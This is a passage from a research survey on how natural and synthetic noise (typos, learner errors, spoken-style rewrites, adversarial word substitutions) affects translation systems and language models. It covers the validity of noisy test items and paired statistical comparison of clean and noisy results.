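Two years later Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, added rules that delete and insert letters. Their program left 60 per cent of the training words alone and gave each of four random edits a 10 per cent chance: deleting a letter ("whale" to "whle"), inserting one ("wxhale"), substituting one ("whalz") or swapping two neighbours ("wahle"). It drew new errors each time the translation system went through the training text. Like Belinkov and Bisk, they tested the system on human errors from Wikipedia corrections and learners' essays, which it never saw in training.

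The table gives the German-to-English scores, with the realised rate of human errors in the first column.

| German words with a human error | Clean training | Training with random edits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 | −0.67 |
| 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 | 0.22 |
| 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 | 3.39 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | 10.85 |

At the heaviest setting, where every word with a recorded error was replaced by an erroneous version, training with random edits recovered half of the points lost to human errors. The same training recovered 28 per cent of the lost points in French and 21 per cent in Czech. Scores on clean text changed by less than a point in all three languages.

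Karpukhin and colleagues trained the German system on one kind of edit at a time, and then on the mixture with one kind missing, to find out which edits helped. The scores below are for the heaviest human errors, where the system scored 12.49 when trained on clean text and 23.34 when trained on the full mixture.

| Edit | Training with this edit only | Training with the other three |
|---|---|---|
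| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Deletions helped most on their own, raising the score by 4.9 points, while substitutions lowered it by half a point. Each single edit changed 10 per cent of the training words, so the middle column compares kinds of error at an equal amount. Leaving deletions out of the mixture also caused the largest drop, 8.4 points. The full mixture is harder to interpret because it changed four times as many words as any single edit and was also more varied.

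Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between letters. The system's filters match fixed letter sequences, and a missing letter shifts everything after it. This would reconcile the two papers. Rule-made errors can prepare a system for human ones if the rules include people's most common error, leaving out letters. In Belinkov and Bisk's German sample, even some pronunciation errors, such as "Trozdem", are single deletions.

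The two experiments also differ in other ways. Karpukhin and colleagues used a newer type of translation system, left more than half of the training words intact, and varied the errors from one training pass to the next, while Belinkov and Bisk made one fixed noisy copy of the training text. Nobody tested these differences separately. Deletion is the best candidate explanation because the German system gained only 2.5 points when deletion was left out, but the ablation does not rule out the other differences.

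Training on random edits also left much of the loss, from half in German to nearly four-fifths in Czech. In French, the final score of 19.43 is barely above the 18.71 that Belinkov and Bisk reached with scrambling and keyboard errors, although the 2019 test was harder, with 54 per cent of words damaged. Many of the French human errors replace a word with another that sounds the same. Random edits seldom do this, so a system trained on them sees few such errors in training.

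#### The Reddit test

Karpukhin and colleagues also tested their training method on MTNT, the collection of Reddit comments with professional translations. It made almost no difference. The English-to-French score fell from 21.1 to 20.6, and the French-to-English score rose from 23.6 to 24.1.

They offer this as a preliminary result and suggest that misspellings are a small part of what makes Reddit text hard. Many of the non-standard spellings are also far from the standard ones. "Catho", short for "catholique", leaves out half of the full word's letters, while the training program made at most one edit per word.

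The English Reddit comments have about 2.2 spelling errors per 100 words. In the tests with inserted human errors, when 1.6 to 3.3 per cent of the words were wrong, training on random edits changed the score by −0.12 in Czech, 0.22 in German and 1.15 in French. With so little noise, a change of half a point in either direction on Reddit is about what one would expect even if the training worked just as well on real misspellings. The Reddit test is therefore weak evidence on whether random edits resemble human typos, but good evidence that a spelling test covers only a small part of what makes social media text difficult.

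Later work on French comments suggests the same. Rosales Núñez, Wisniewski and Seddah (2021), in *Noisy UGC Translation at the Character Level*, labelled the unusual features in 400 sentences, the 100 best and 100 worst translations from each of two systems. Names and erratic capitals were the most common features of the worst translations. Names were also common in the best ones, so erratic capitals are the clearer sign of a poor translation. The system that worked letter by letter often garbled names, for example turning the username "Cllaude468" into "Claudea64666". It also scored below the better subword system on the social media tests, although researchers had expected letter-based systems to cope better with irregular spelling. The random edits in the 2019 training would not have prepared a system for a sentence in capitals or an unfamiliar username.

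### Amount against kind

The training experiments and KaziText mostly answer different questions, though their results seem to conflict. KaziText measured how much performance a system loses at a given amount of noise, and Náplava and colleagues concluded from it that the number of errors matters far more than the mix. The training experiments measured whether training on one kind of error protects against another. Two kinds of error could lower a system's score by the same number of points per wrong word and still need different fixes. A developer can therefore estimate the loss mainly from the number of errors, but has to know which errors users make in order to reduce it.

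The loss depends on the kind of error as well as the amount. Belinkov and Bisk also built a system that represents each word by the average of its letters' values, so the order of the letters has no effect. It scored 34.26 on French whether the words were clean or completely scrambled, 12.58 with human errors and 4.27 with keyboard errors. This design is extreme, but systems in common use also react very differently to different errors at the same rate.

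Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, measured this directly. They used one of four rules to add errors to between 10 and 100 per cent of the words in a translation test, and fitted a straight line to the loss in COMET, a trained model's score for a translation based on the source and a human reference. The table gives the slope of each line for English to French, as the number of COMET points a system would lose if every word had an error of that kind.

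| System | Doubled letter | Missing letter | Swapped letters | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS (small, one language pair) | 47.4 | 64.3 | 71.0 | 73.4 |
| NLLB (3.3 billion parameters, 202 languages) | 3.6 | 21.6 | 21.8 | 25.1 |
| Tower (7 billion parameters, language model) | 2.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.3 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 8.2 |

The larger systems, now old themselves, lost far less to every kind of error than OPUS did, but the relative differences between kinds of error were larger. A keyboard error lowered OPUS's score about one and a half times as much as a doubled letter, and Tower's more than nine times as much. On the fitted line, doubled letters in 10 per cent of the words would lower Tower's score by 0.3 points, and keyboard errors by 2.7. The order can also change between systems. Missing letters hurt GPT-3.5 more than swapped letters did, while the reverse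 was true for OPUS.

Fragmented tokens do not fully explain these gaps. When Peters and Martins damaged every word of a Korean text, the output of Tower's tokenizer overlapped with the clean tokens almost as much for keyboard errors (an F1 of 71.9) as for doubled letters (74.8). Yet keyboard errors lowered Tower's scores on translation from Korean about three times as much. A likely reason is that doubling a letter keeps the original letter, while hitting a wrong key replaces it.

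KaziText's similar slopes are consistent with this, because its mixtures contain both harmless and harmful kinds of error, whose effects partly average out. A keyboard generator makes only one kind of error, so that average does not apply to it.

#### An experiment that would separate the two

Peters and Martins compared rule-based errors with each other. To compare human errors with rule-based ones, a researcher needs both to affect the same share of the text and the same words, because errors in important words lower performance more, as Ravichander and colleagues found when they damaged only nouns and adjectives. The retyped question about the Lama shows how such a comparison could work. Ignoring capitals, each version below has one wrong word in seven and one wrong character in 33.

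| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Human error | What has a Lama determied to do? |
| Program's error in the same word | What has a Lama detetmined to do? |
| Program's error in a random word | What has a Lsma determined to do? |

The researcher would do this for every error in a large set of typed questions and run one system on all three versions. A difference in score between "determied" and "detetmined" would come from the kind of error, and a difference between "detetmined" and "Lsma" would come from its position. If people's errors and the program's errors in the same words lowered the score equally, developers could replace human typists with a program that makes errors at the right rate and in the right words.

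Research on large language models has only come close to this design. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) properly controls the amount of error. It defines the error rate as token edits divided by the number of tokens that the program may change, and tests four types of learner error at rates of 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Real learners' texts usually have rates between 10 and 20 per cent. But a program makes all the errors, and the study measures social bias rather than accuracy, so its results cannot show whether human or generated errors reduce accuracy more.

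*Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) tests language models on benchmark questions with typos, with the phrasing of a second-language speaker, and with both, which can show whether the effects of the two kinds of noise add up or make each other worse. The typos come from MulTypo at its usual three settings. The paper compares each condition as a whole, without matching the amount of error across conditions.

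Zhao and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they gave a Gemma model naive typos, MulTypo's typos and human errors from Wikipedia at the same three nominal rates. The Wikipedia errors did less harm than the naive typos in 8 of the 15 combinations of task and rate, about what chance would give if neither kind were milder. They did less harm on arithmetic and more harm on translation at every rate. At the heaviest rate, they did more harm in four of the five tasks. The differences depend on the task as much as on the source of the errors, and because the rates were nominal, the share of words changed may not have been equal.

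### Are common misspellings easier?

Zhao and colleagues suggested that models handle realistic typos better because similar typos appeared in their training data. If so, the same number of errors will do less harm when they are errors people commonly make, and a test that uses a program to generate rare errors will overstate how much real typos reduce performance.

Belinkov and Bisk trained a French system on human errors that included many copies of the test misspellings, and those misspellings lowered its performance only slightly. This shows that repeated exposure to a misspelling in training can have a large effect. Web text contains far fewer copies of any one misspelling, so the effect could be much smaller for models trained on it.

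Sperduti and Moreo describe two older studies that support the idea. In the 2007 experiment on sorting documents by topic, classifiers did better on real noise from call-centre logs, emails and text messages than on generated noise. The real noise had regular patterns, because people reused the same abbreviations and repeated their own mistakes. In 2020 Dong Nguyen and Jack Grieve found that methods for representing words as numbers captured deliberate spellings such as "goooood" better than accidental ones. Writers use such spellings in similar contexts, to stress an opinion, while accidental errors are scattered. Both studies tested much simpler systems than today's, and neither separates an error's familiarity from its other properties.

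Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* tests whether training on web text makes models robust to human errors, using nine multilingual models with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters. Their scores fell by 2.3 to 4.3 points on average across three tasks, although a keyboard program generated the errors in one task. The mT5 models, which were trained on the most text, lost the least. But Falcon and BLOOM lost more than two smaller models trained on less text.

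The comparison of languages fits the idea even less well. English has the most web text, so models should have seen its misspellings most often. On sentence inference, where the errors did come from Wikipedia, English had the largest loss for all nine models, tied with German for one. The oldest model, mBERT, lost 10.6 points in English and 4.7 in Turkish, although the program had changed 14 per cent of the English words and 15 per cent of the Turkish. The paper attributes the English losses to the quantity of noise and the types of words affected. Quantity cannot explain the gap with Turkish, so the words or the errors probably do. The models also had more to lose in English because their clean scores were higher, but the difference in clean scores is too small to explain a loss twice as large.

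The effect of a typo also depends on how familiar the original word is. In *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022) studied search systems that turn a question and each passage into lists of numbers and return the closest passages. When they gave every word in a question a 20 per cent chance of a typo, the share of relevant passages that appeared in the top 50 results fell from 73.5 to 46.5 per cent. When they limited the typos to phrases that the question shared with the correct passage, mostly names, it fell to 34.2 per cent, even though fewer words could be misspelled. The rarer a misspelled word had been in the training questions, the worse the search results were. A typo in a rare name may remove the system's only clue to the right passage.

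The design of a list of human errors therefore affects how hard the test is. If common errors are easier, Belinkov and Bisk made their test too hard by picking rare errors as often as common ones. In *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings* (2022), Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues drew errors from Wikipedia corrections in proportion to their frequency. For the Spanish word "de", their program picked "del" 52 per cent of the time and "se" 32 per cent. Both are real words, and some of the edits behind them were probably changes of grammar or phrasing rather than corrections of slips.

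They also asked language experts whether the resulting sentences could realistically have come from a user who was hurried, careless or not a native speaker. With the noise set to affect between 5 and 20 per cent of words, the experts found about 95 per cent of the French, Spanish, German and Hindi sentences realistic. They rejected some combinations of error and word, such as "Son Diego" for "San Diego". They found 92 per cent of the Japanese sentences realistic but only 86 per cent of the Chinese ones, and the team dropped both languages.

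The experts found types of error specific to one language, such as words replaced by homophones in Chinese, wrong conversions into Chinese characters in Japanese, and anglicised spellings in Turkish. A keyboard rule written for English would not produce any of these, however often it was applied.

A direct test of familiarity would need a model whose training text is public. A researcher could count how often each misspelling occurs in that text, then compare how the model handles a common and a rare misspelling of the same word, both made by the same kind of edit. For example, "recieve" and "reecive" both swap two neighbouring letters of "receive", but people write the first far more often. If the model handled common misspellings better across thousands of such pairs, frequency would be the most likely reason, because the word, its position in the sentence and the amount of noise would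 be the same within each pair.

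## Whether the noisy text still means the same

The losses described so far count against the system only if the noisy question still has the same correct answer as the clean one. A noisy item is valid if a person can still recover the original meaning and the correct answer from it. The table shows three hand-made versions of "What is the capital of Australia?", for which the answer key lists Canberra.

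| Noisy question | What a reader can recover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capitel of Australia? | Australia, so Canberra | Valid |
| What is the capital of Austrlia? | Australia or Austria, each one letter away | Ambiguous |
| What is the capital of Austria? | Austria, so Vienna | Different question |

A system that answers "Vienna" to the last question is right about the question it received, but it loses the mark because of a fault in the test. Invalid items alone can produce a large drop. Suppose a system answers 80 per cent of clean questions correctly and copes perfectly with every valid noisy version. If one item in ten is invalid and the system gets no marks for those, its score falls to 72 per cent, and the test shows a robustness drop of 8 points for a system with no weakness.

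Validity also depends on the task. Almost any change of meaning alters a sentence's correct translation, but a film review can change a good deal and still be negative. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of texts altered to fool classifiers, includes a review in which a program replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", turning a negative opinion into a positive one. People checked only whether texts in this collection still had their correct labels, which is an easier test to pass than keeping the whole meaning.

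### What people make of generated text

Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to compare perturbed texts with the originals. Each participant judged 30 texts with character-level errors, repeated words, wrong verb agreement or a changed tense, and on average 94 per cent were understandable and kept their meaning. Each then judged 20 texts in which a program had deleted a word, substituted a synonym, added or removed a negation, or changed the word order. Only 39 per cent still made sense and kept the correct answer. Another 12 per cent made sense but needed a different answer, and 49 per cent no longer made sense.

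Typos therefore look much safer than changes to whole words. The 94 per cent may be too high, though, because the participants could see the originals. A reader who sees only the noisy version would probably recover less.

The user study also weakens one of the paper's results. Three annotators checked the deletions, synonyms and negations before any models were tested, spending about a minute on each text. They corrected the answers where they could and discarded texts that made no sense, until they had 200 for each dataset. They did not check the texts with changed word order, although these were in the user study's risky group. Changing the word order lowered the score of ELMo, a 2018 model, from 84.8 to 62.9 on sorting questions by type. Some of that drop may come from questions that no longer made sense.

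Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) checked far more text for *Adversarial GLUE*, a harder version of the widely used GLUE set of English tests. They built it by running attack programs that search for changes that make a model fail. They report that around 90 per cent of the resulting items either changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but their detailed figures support a smaller share.

They filtered the items in two stages. Software dropped any item that did not fool all three target models or had more than 15 per cent of its words changed. Five trained annotators then answered each remaining item, and the team kept it only if at least four agreed on the original answer. The table averages the results for five attacks that alter words.

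| Task | Software removed | People removed | Kept | Share of items people saw that they rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 77.6% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 53% |
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 80.8% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Sentence inference (RTE) | 77.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% | 58% |
| Does this sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 82.1% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 70% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 84.7% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 68% |

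Software removed most of the discarded items, often because they failed to fool a second model, which is no sign that their meaning had changed. People rejected between 53 and 71 per cent of the items they saw, but this high rate does not carry over to everything the attacks produced. An item whose meaning has changed will seem to fool every competent model, so choosing items that fool all three models probably collects invalid ones. The limit on changed words has the opposite effect.

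TextBugger, the only one of the five attacks that uses just typos, did best. People rejected between 22 and 54 per cent of its items, depending on the task, compared with 50 to 83 per cent for the other four. This agrees with the user study of Moradi and Samwald, even though TextBugger aims its typos at the words that most affect the model's output.

Annotators would also have rejected some unaltered items. On such items in GLUE, individual annotators matched the official answer 80 to 89 per cent of the time. If each annotator is right 85 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least four out of five will choose the right answer for 84 per cent of items, so the four-out-of-five rule would remove about one unaltered item in six.

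The items that passed were still hard for the models of 2021. DeBERTa, which the attacks had not targeted, averaged 92.7 on the original tests and 60.9 on the finished benchmark, which also includes some hand-written items. The attacks produced many bad questions, but they also exposed real weaknesses in the models.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about short reviews, both unaltered and altered by nine word-replacement attacks. Participants gave the original sentiment to 88.8 per cent of the unaltered reviews and 71.9 per cent of the altered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 points by which people missed the official label on altered reviews. The share for altered reviews varied widely by attack, from 55.4 per cent for two of them, little better than guessing between positive and negative, to 87.5 per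 cent for another. The number of replaced words had no measurable effect on this share.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also separate validity from naturalness, the impression that a person wrote the text. Participants suspected a computer in 60.3 per cent of the altered reviews and 21.4 per cent of the originals. Text can have either property without the other, since a clumsy sentence may be clear and a fluent one may have the wrong meaning. MulTypo's raters judged how natural its typos were, so their ratings don't show whether the meaning survived.

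Validity rates from different papers are hard to compare. BAE was one of the two weakest attacks in this survey, but 82 per cent of its successful reviews kept their sentiment in the 2021 comparison with crowd workers described earlier. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) attributes such differences to the lack of standard settings. The rates depend on the instructions, the strictness of the evaluators and the choice of texts, so a fair comparison needs the same evaluators for every method.

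### Noise that starts with people

Text that people wrote or translated can lose its meaning too. Ravichander and colleagues took 100 *NoiseQA* questions that professionals had translated into Hindi and Google's software had translated back into English. BERT had answered these questions correctly in the original English but not in the back-translated version. A native speaker then sorted them.

| What had happened to the question | Share |
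|---|---|
| It asked for a different type of answer | 31% |
| It was a fair paraphrase with the same answer | 30% |
| It was ungrammatical or meaningless | 12% |
| It had swapped who did what to whom | 10% |
| It had a damaged name | 8% |
| It had lost an article such as "the" | 2% |

In one of the swapped questions, "What earlier market did the Grainger Market replace?" became "Which earlier market replaced Granger's market?", which reverses the roles of the two markets. The failures are clearly BERT's errors only where the question was a fair paraphrase, or perhaps where it was missing articles. A reader might also work out some of the damaged names from the passage. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of all the translated questions were invalid.

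The same problem affects speech. Ravichander and colleagues examined 50 questions that BERT answered correctly in writing but not after speech recognition. In 28 per cent of them, the recogniser had produced a meaningless question that no system could have answered. In 14 per cent, the transcript differed from the original only in punctuation, so BERT had failed on questions that any reader would understand. The recogniser made more errors on human voices than on the synthetic one, so some of the extra drop in BERT's accuracy with human voices probably came from questions that nobody could have answered.

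### Second-language English and typos

*Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* measures validity alongside the scores of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers tested every question clean, with typos, in the style of a second-language speaker of English (ESL), and with both changes. They produced the ESL style with Trans-EnV, a program whose rules drop articles, reorder words, break verb agreement and change vocabulary. It has separate settings for eight first languages, including Arabic, French and Mandarin.

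The experiment covered six benchmarks. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, averaged over the eight language settings at MulTypo's heaviest typo rate, 70 per cent.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Points lost to second-language style | Points lost to typos | Points lost to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 19.6 | 5.8 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 20.2 | 6.6 | 28.2 |
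| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2 | 21.5 | 19.1 | 39.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 19.4 | 18.8 | 36.2 |

Typos separate the stronger models from the weaker ones, but the second-language style lowered every model's score by about 20 points. One likely reason is that the rewriting removed information from some of the problems, which would affect all models by a similar amount.

The human checks support this explanation. Two members of the team compared a sample of rewritten prompts with the originals, and a third settled disagreements. A prompt passed only if it kept both its overall meaning and the information needed for the task. Between 60.0 and 73.3 per cent of the second-language prompts passed, depending on the language setting, so more than a quarter failed. That would be enough to explain a 20-point loss, although the sample included only ten of the arithmetic problems.

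With typos alone, 88.3 per cent of prompts passed at the 10 per cent rate, 76.7 per cent at 40 per cent and 63.3 per cent at 70 per cent. These checks seem stricter than a test of whether the answer can still be found, because GPT-5.2 solved 91.0 per cent of the arithmetic problems at the highest rate. Arithmetic may also have been less affected than the other tasks, since MulTypo never alters numbers.

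The team then checked prompts with both kinds of noise, and 91.7, 79.2 and 70.8 per cent passed at the three typo rates. The first two figures are higher than any for the second-language style alone, even though adding typos cannot restore lost meaning. The prompts with both kinds of noise came from only 12 originals, and those with the second-language style alone came from 45, which suggests that the results of such small checks depend heavily on which prompts they include.

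To test whether the effects of the two kinds of noise add up, the paper uses an interaction score:

interaction = (loss from style + loss from typos) − loss from both

A positive score means the combination did less harm than the sum of the separate losses. The average score was close to zero on GSM8K but positive on MMLU (knowledge questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation). Invalid items could produce a positive score without any interaction inside the model, because typos cannot further harm a question that the rewriting has already made unanswerable.

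On IFEval, which tests whether replies obey explicit instructions, GPT-5.2's score fell by 25.5 points with the heaviest typos and by 14.1 with the second-language style. A program checks the replies, and the researchers note that typos may alter the keywords it looks for. If the instruction misspells a word that the reply must contain, a model that follows the text as written could fail the check.

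The researchers kept the failed prompts in the test. They attribute the losses to the whole transformation, including any lost meaning, and suggest repeating the analysis on prompts that preserved the task.

### Typed and spoken-style questions

Hu and colleagues also measured changes of meaning in their comparison of typing and dictation, but they used a language model to do it. They simulated dictation without human speakers by having Qwen2.5-7B rewrite each written question as a transcript of speech, either conversational, with hesitations and false starts, or in the more careful style of a prepared talk. The model also produced tidied versions of the conversational transcripts, to imitate dictation tools. They generated the typing errors with fixed rules that did not change numbers.

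Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from six benchmarks, with five random seeds for each combination. The conversational style lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark and raised it in one, counting only changes whose 95 per cent confidence interval across the seeds excluded zero. Averaged over all the alterations, spoken-style input lowered accuracy on arithmetic and coding by six to seven points more than typing errors did, but there was no difference on the two multiple-choice benchmarks.

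The rewriting instructions forbade changing numbers, names or facts. Qwen2.5-7B then judged whether each new version still asked the same question. Hu and colleagues' headline results include every item, but they also recalculated the accuracy losses using only the items that passed. The table gives both losses as a share of clean accuracy.

| Version | Judged the same question | Loss on all items | Loss on items judged the same |
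|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared talk | 94% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Conversation | 89% | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Conversation, tidied in the same order | 83% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Conversation, compressed | 73% | 24.1% | 14.9% |

By this measure, altered questions account for nearly two-fifths of the loss from compression but very little of the loss from conversational style. The loss from neighbouring-key typos fell only slightly, from 5.0 to 4.6 per cent.

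One model both wrote the versions and judged them, so it may have missed its own mistakes. Hu and colleagues read 20 arithmetic problems that the judge had passed and that Llama-3.1-8B had solved in written but not conversational form. The meaning had changed in three of them. The recalculation also raised the loss for a control that only moved the question in front of the facts, from 3.0 per cent on all items to 23.3 per cent on those judged to have the same meaning. Moving a question does not change what it asks, so the judge had probably passed an untypical selection of items.

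In 11 of the 20 problems, the model attached a fact to the wrong thing. In one problem, a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and the solver must work out how many plays remain for two DVDs played 356 and 135 times. The correct answer is 1,509. In the transcript the limit appeared in a long chain of clauses, and the model applied it to the pair, which gave 509. Hu and colleagues treat this as a failure of comprehension, but the question could also be ambiguous if the transcript left human readers unsure what the limit applied to. Having people solve the problems from the transcripts alone would settle this.

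Other recent work uses automatic judges with better safeguards. In *perturber*, Llama-3.3-70B, which is larger than the model that writes the alterations, judges each of 313 pairs three times. The paper also reports the edit distance for each type of alteration, which shows whether the judge is approving text that has hardly changed. Formatting changes kept the meaning every time, and word-level changes did so 74 per cent of the time. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses a model to judge 100 items for each combination of benchmark and alteration. For the riskiest alterations, which include typos and deleted words, three experts also label 35 items per combination, so their labels can be compared with the model's.

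### Ambiguous messages from real users

Removing invalid items may seem to make a test too easy, because real users send ambiguous and garbled messages, and handling them could be the hardest part of a system's work.

Ambiguous messages matter, but a benchmark with one fixed answer per question cannot score them properly. If a user types "What is the capital of Austrlia?", a good assistant might ask which country the user means, and that reply would be scored as wrong. They need a separate test in which a clarifying question can count as a success. A developer should also count meaningless transcripts from a speech recogniser, since they are failures of the whole product, but the remedy is a better recogniser or a request to repeat the question.

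The objection is stronger when a filter removes items for being difficult. In every task of the GLUE-based benchmark, the filter removed more items because annotators disagreed than because they agreed on a new answer. An item that three out of five people read correctly is hard but answerable, and users will send messages like it.

Hu and colleagues reported the loss both on all items and on the valid ones, which avoids choosing between them. Having people answer the same noisy items would be even more informative. If human accuracy also fell by ten points, a system that lost ten points would be no more fragile than people are.

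## Pairing clean and noisy versions of the same utterance

A checker needs the clean version of a question to judge whether the noisy version still means the same thing. Pairing the two also makes a drop in scores easier to interpret, because topic, length and genre stay the same and only the noise differs. Without pairs, a researcher has to compare different texts, such as social media posts and news articles, and can't tell how much of the gap in scores comes from noise. MTNT has this problem because its Reddit comments have no clean versions.

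An unpaired comparison can make noise look either disastrous or harmless. In *Understanding the Impact of UGC Specificities on Translation Quality*, Rosales Núñez, Seddah and Wisniewski (2021) trained the same design of French-to-English translation system twice, once on parliamentary proceedings and news commentary and once on subtitles. They then measured the BLEU scores of both versions on social media posts and on news.

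| Training text | Social media posts | News | Apparent cost of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceedings and commentary | 15.4 | 27.4 | 12.0 |
| Subtitles | 27.5 | 26.7 | −0.8 |

The copy trained on subtitles did slightly better on posts than on news, partly because chatty dialogue resembles social media. BLEU scores on posts are also inflated because posts are full of usernames, links and emojis that look the same in both languages, so a system gains points by copying text it can't translate. The untranslated French posts scored 15.1 against the English references, almost as high as the first copy's output, while untranslated news scored 2.7.

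One of the researchers then wrote clean versions of 400 of the posts. A system of the same design scored 28.6 on the originals and 33.6 on the clean versions, a 5-point loss that had not shown up in the comparison with news.

### How pairing sharpens a result

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions in both a clean and a noisy version, with these results.

| | Noisy version right | Noisy version wrong |
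|---|---|---|
| Clean version right | 790 | 60 |
| Clean version wrong | 20 | 130 |

The clean score is 85 per cent and the noisy score 81 per cent. Only the 80 questions whose result changed affect the difference. If *b* is the number that went from right to wrong, *c* the number that went the other way and *n* the number of pairs, then

drop = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = (60 − 20) / 1,000 = 4 points

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √78.4 / 1,000 ≈ 0.9 points

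The standard error is the typical distance between this estimate and the drop that would be measured with an unlimited supply of similar questions. That drop is probably within about two standard errors of the estimate, so between 2.3 and 5.7 points.

If the researcher had instead used 1,000 clean questions and 1,000 unrelated noisy ones, with the same two scores, each set would bring its own sampling error:

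standard error = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000 + 0.81 × 0.19 / 1,000) ≈ 1.7 points

The likely range then widens to between 0.7 and 7.3 points. Matching the precision of the pairs would take about 3,600 questions in each set.

Pairing helps because a question that is easy in its clean version is usually easy in its noisy one too. If the clean result did not help predict the noisy result, about 162 questions would go from right to wrong (19 per cent of 850) and 122 from wrong to right (81 per cent of 150). The paired formula would then also give 1.7 points, so pairing would gain nothing. Readers can't tell from the scores alone which case applies, so researchers need to publish *b* and *c* as well.

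The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the usual significance test for paired results in 1947. If noise had no effect, a changed result would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the split is from even:

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 40² / 80 = 20

Values above 3.84 occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, and values of 20 or more less than once in 100,000 tests. When few answers change, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. In a pilot with 100 pairs, six answers changing from right to wrong and two from wrong to right would give the same 4-point drop, but eight coin tosses split at least that unevenly 29 per cent of the time.

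Some results change even without noise, as Hu and colleagues found when they ran identical questions twice. These changes should go both ways about equally, so they increase the standard error without shifting the drop. Shared passages are a worse problem. In a reading test, several questions often depend on one passage, and one unlucky error in the passage can spoil them all. The formula treats the questions as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

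BLEU scores a whole test set, so there are no right and wrong items to count. Researchers estimate its uncertainty by randomly resampling the sentences many times and measuring how much the score varies. To keep the benefit of pairing, each sample has to include both the clean and noisy versions of the same sentences. Rosales Núñez and colleagues resampled in this way and report intervals less than 0.3 BLEU points wide, although some of their sets had as few as 40 sentences. Such narrow intervals are surprising for sets that small, and differences of a point or two between the sets deserve caution.

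### Five ways to make a pair

A program that generates noise starts from a clean sentence, so each noisy version already has a clean counterpart. Noisy text collected from people has no clean version until somebody writes one, which means guessing what the author meant. The table lists how researchers have obtained pairs.

| Method | What exists first | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| A program adds noise to clean text | Clean version | The errors sit in edited prose that no hurried user wrote |
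| People retype or read out clean text | Clean version | The wording stays edited, and the copyist sees the correct spelling |
| People rewrite clean text on instruction | Clean version | Texts that nobody can alter drop out |
| People normalise found text | Noisy version | The clean version is one person's interpretation |
| Researchers take two versions from an edit history | Both | Editors change the content as well as the form |

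When the clean version comes first, nobody can dispute it. But the noisy version may be unlike anything a user would send, as with the retyped *NoiseQA* questions, and the selection of examples can be biased, as with the requests that Krone and colleagues left out.

When researchers normalise found text to make the clean version, the noise is real, but the clean version can contain information that the noisy one lacks. A person normalising a post can read the whole thread, look up a game or ask a fan what an abbreviation means, and then write the answer into the clean sentence. Part of the measured drop in performance then comes from missing context, which correct spelling alone would not have supplied.

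Normalising is also slow. Rosales Núñez and colleagues spent 200 hours on their 400 sentences. Náplava and colleagues regard authentic text with human corrections as the ideal test, but they built a noise generator, KaziText, because annotating such text across many tasks and languages would take too much work. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2024), in *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content*, wanted millions of pairs to train a model that gives a post and its standard version similar numerical representations. Most collections for testing translation on user text have only a few thousand sentences, so Nishimwe and colleagues generated the training noise with programs from *NL-Augmenter* and kept the human-normalised pairs for testing.

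### One post, several clean versions

Take an invented post, "well go 2 the shop l8r lol". Most readers can decode "2" and "l8r", but the first word allows two clean versions:

- "We'll go to the shop later, lol." The writer and somebody else are going.
- "Well, go to the shop later, lol." The writer is telling the reader to go.

A French translation would use a different verb form for each reading. If the normaliser chooses the first, a system that translates the noisy post as an instruction loses the mark, even though its reading was reasonable. In the clean version, the apostrophe removes the ambiguity. Even a system that handled every abbreviation correctly would lose points on posts like this, and the test would count the loss as a weakness against noise.

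The normaliser must also decide what to do with "lol". Bawden and Sagot (2023) note in *RoCS-MT* that researchers have no agreed way to normalise such text, and describe the extremes. The table applies four approaches to the first reading of the post. The word error rate counts the missing apostrophe as an error, but not differences in capitals or commas.

| Approach | Clean version | Word error rate of the post |
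|---|---|---|
| Expand every short form | We'll go to the shop later laughing out loud | 6/9, or 67% |
| Keep short forms that people rarely expand | We'll go to the shop later, lol. | 3/7, or 43% |
| Remove marks of online chat | We'll go to the shop later. | 4/6, or 67% |
| Change one targeted expression | well go 2 the shop later lol | 1/7, or 14% |

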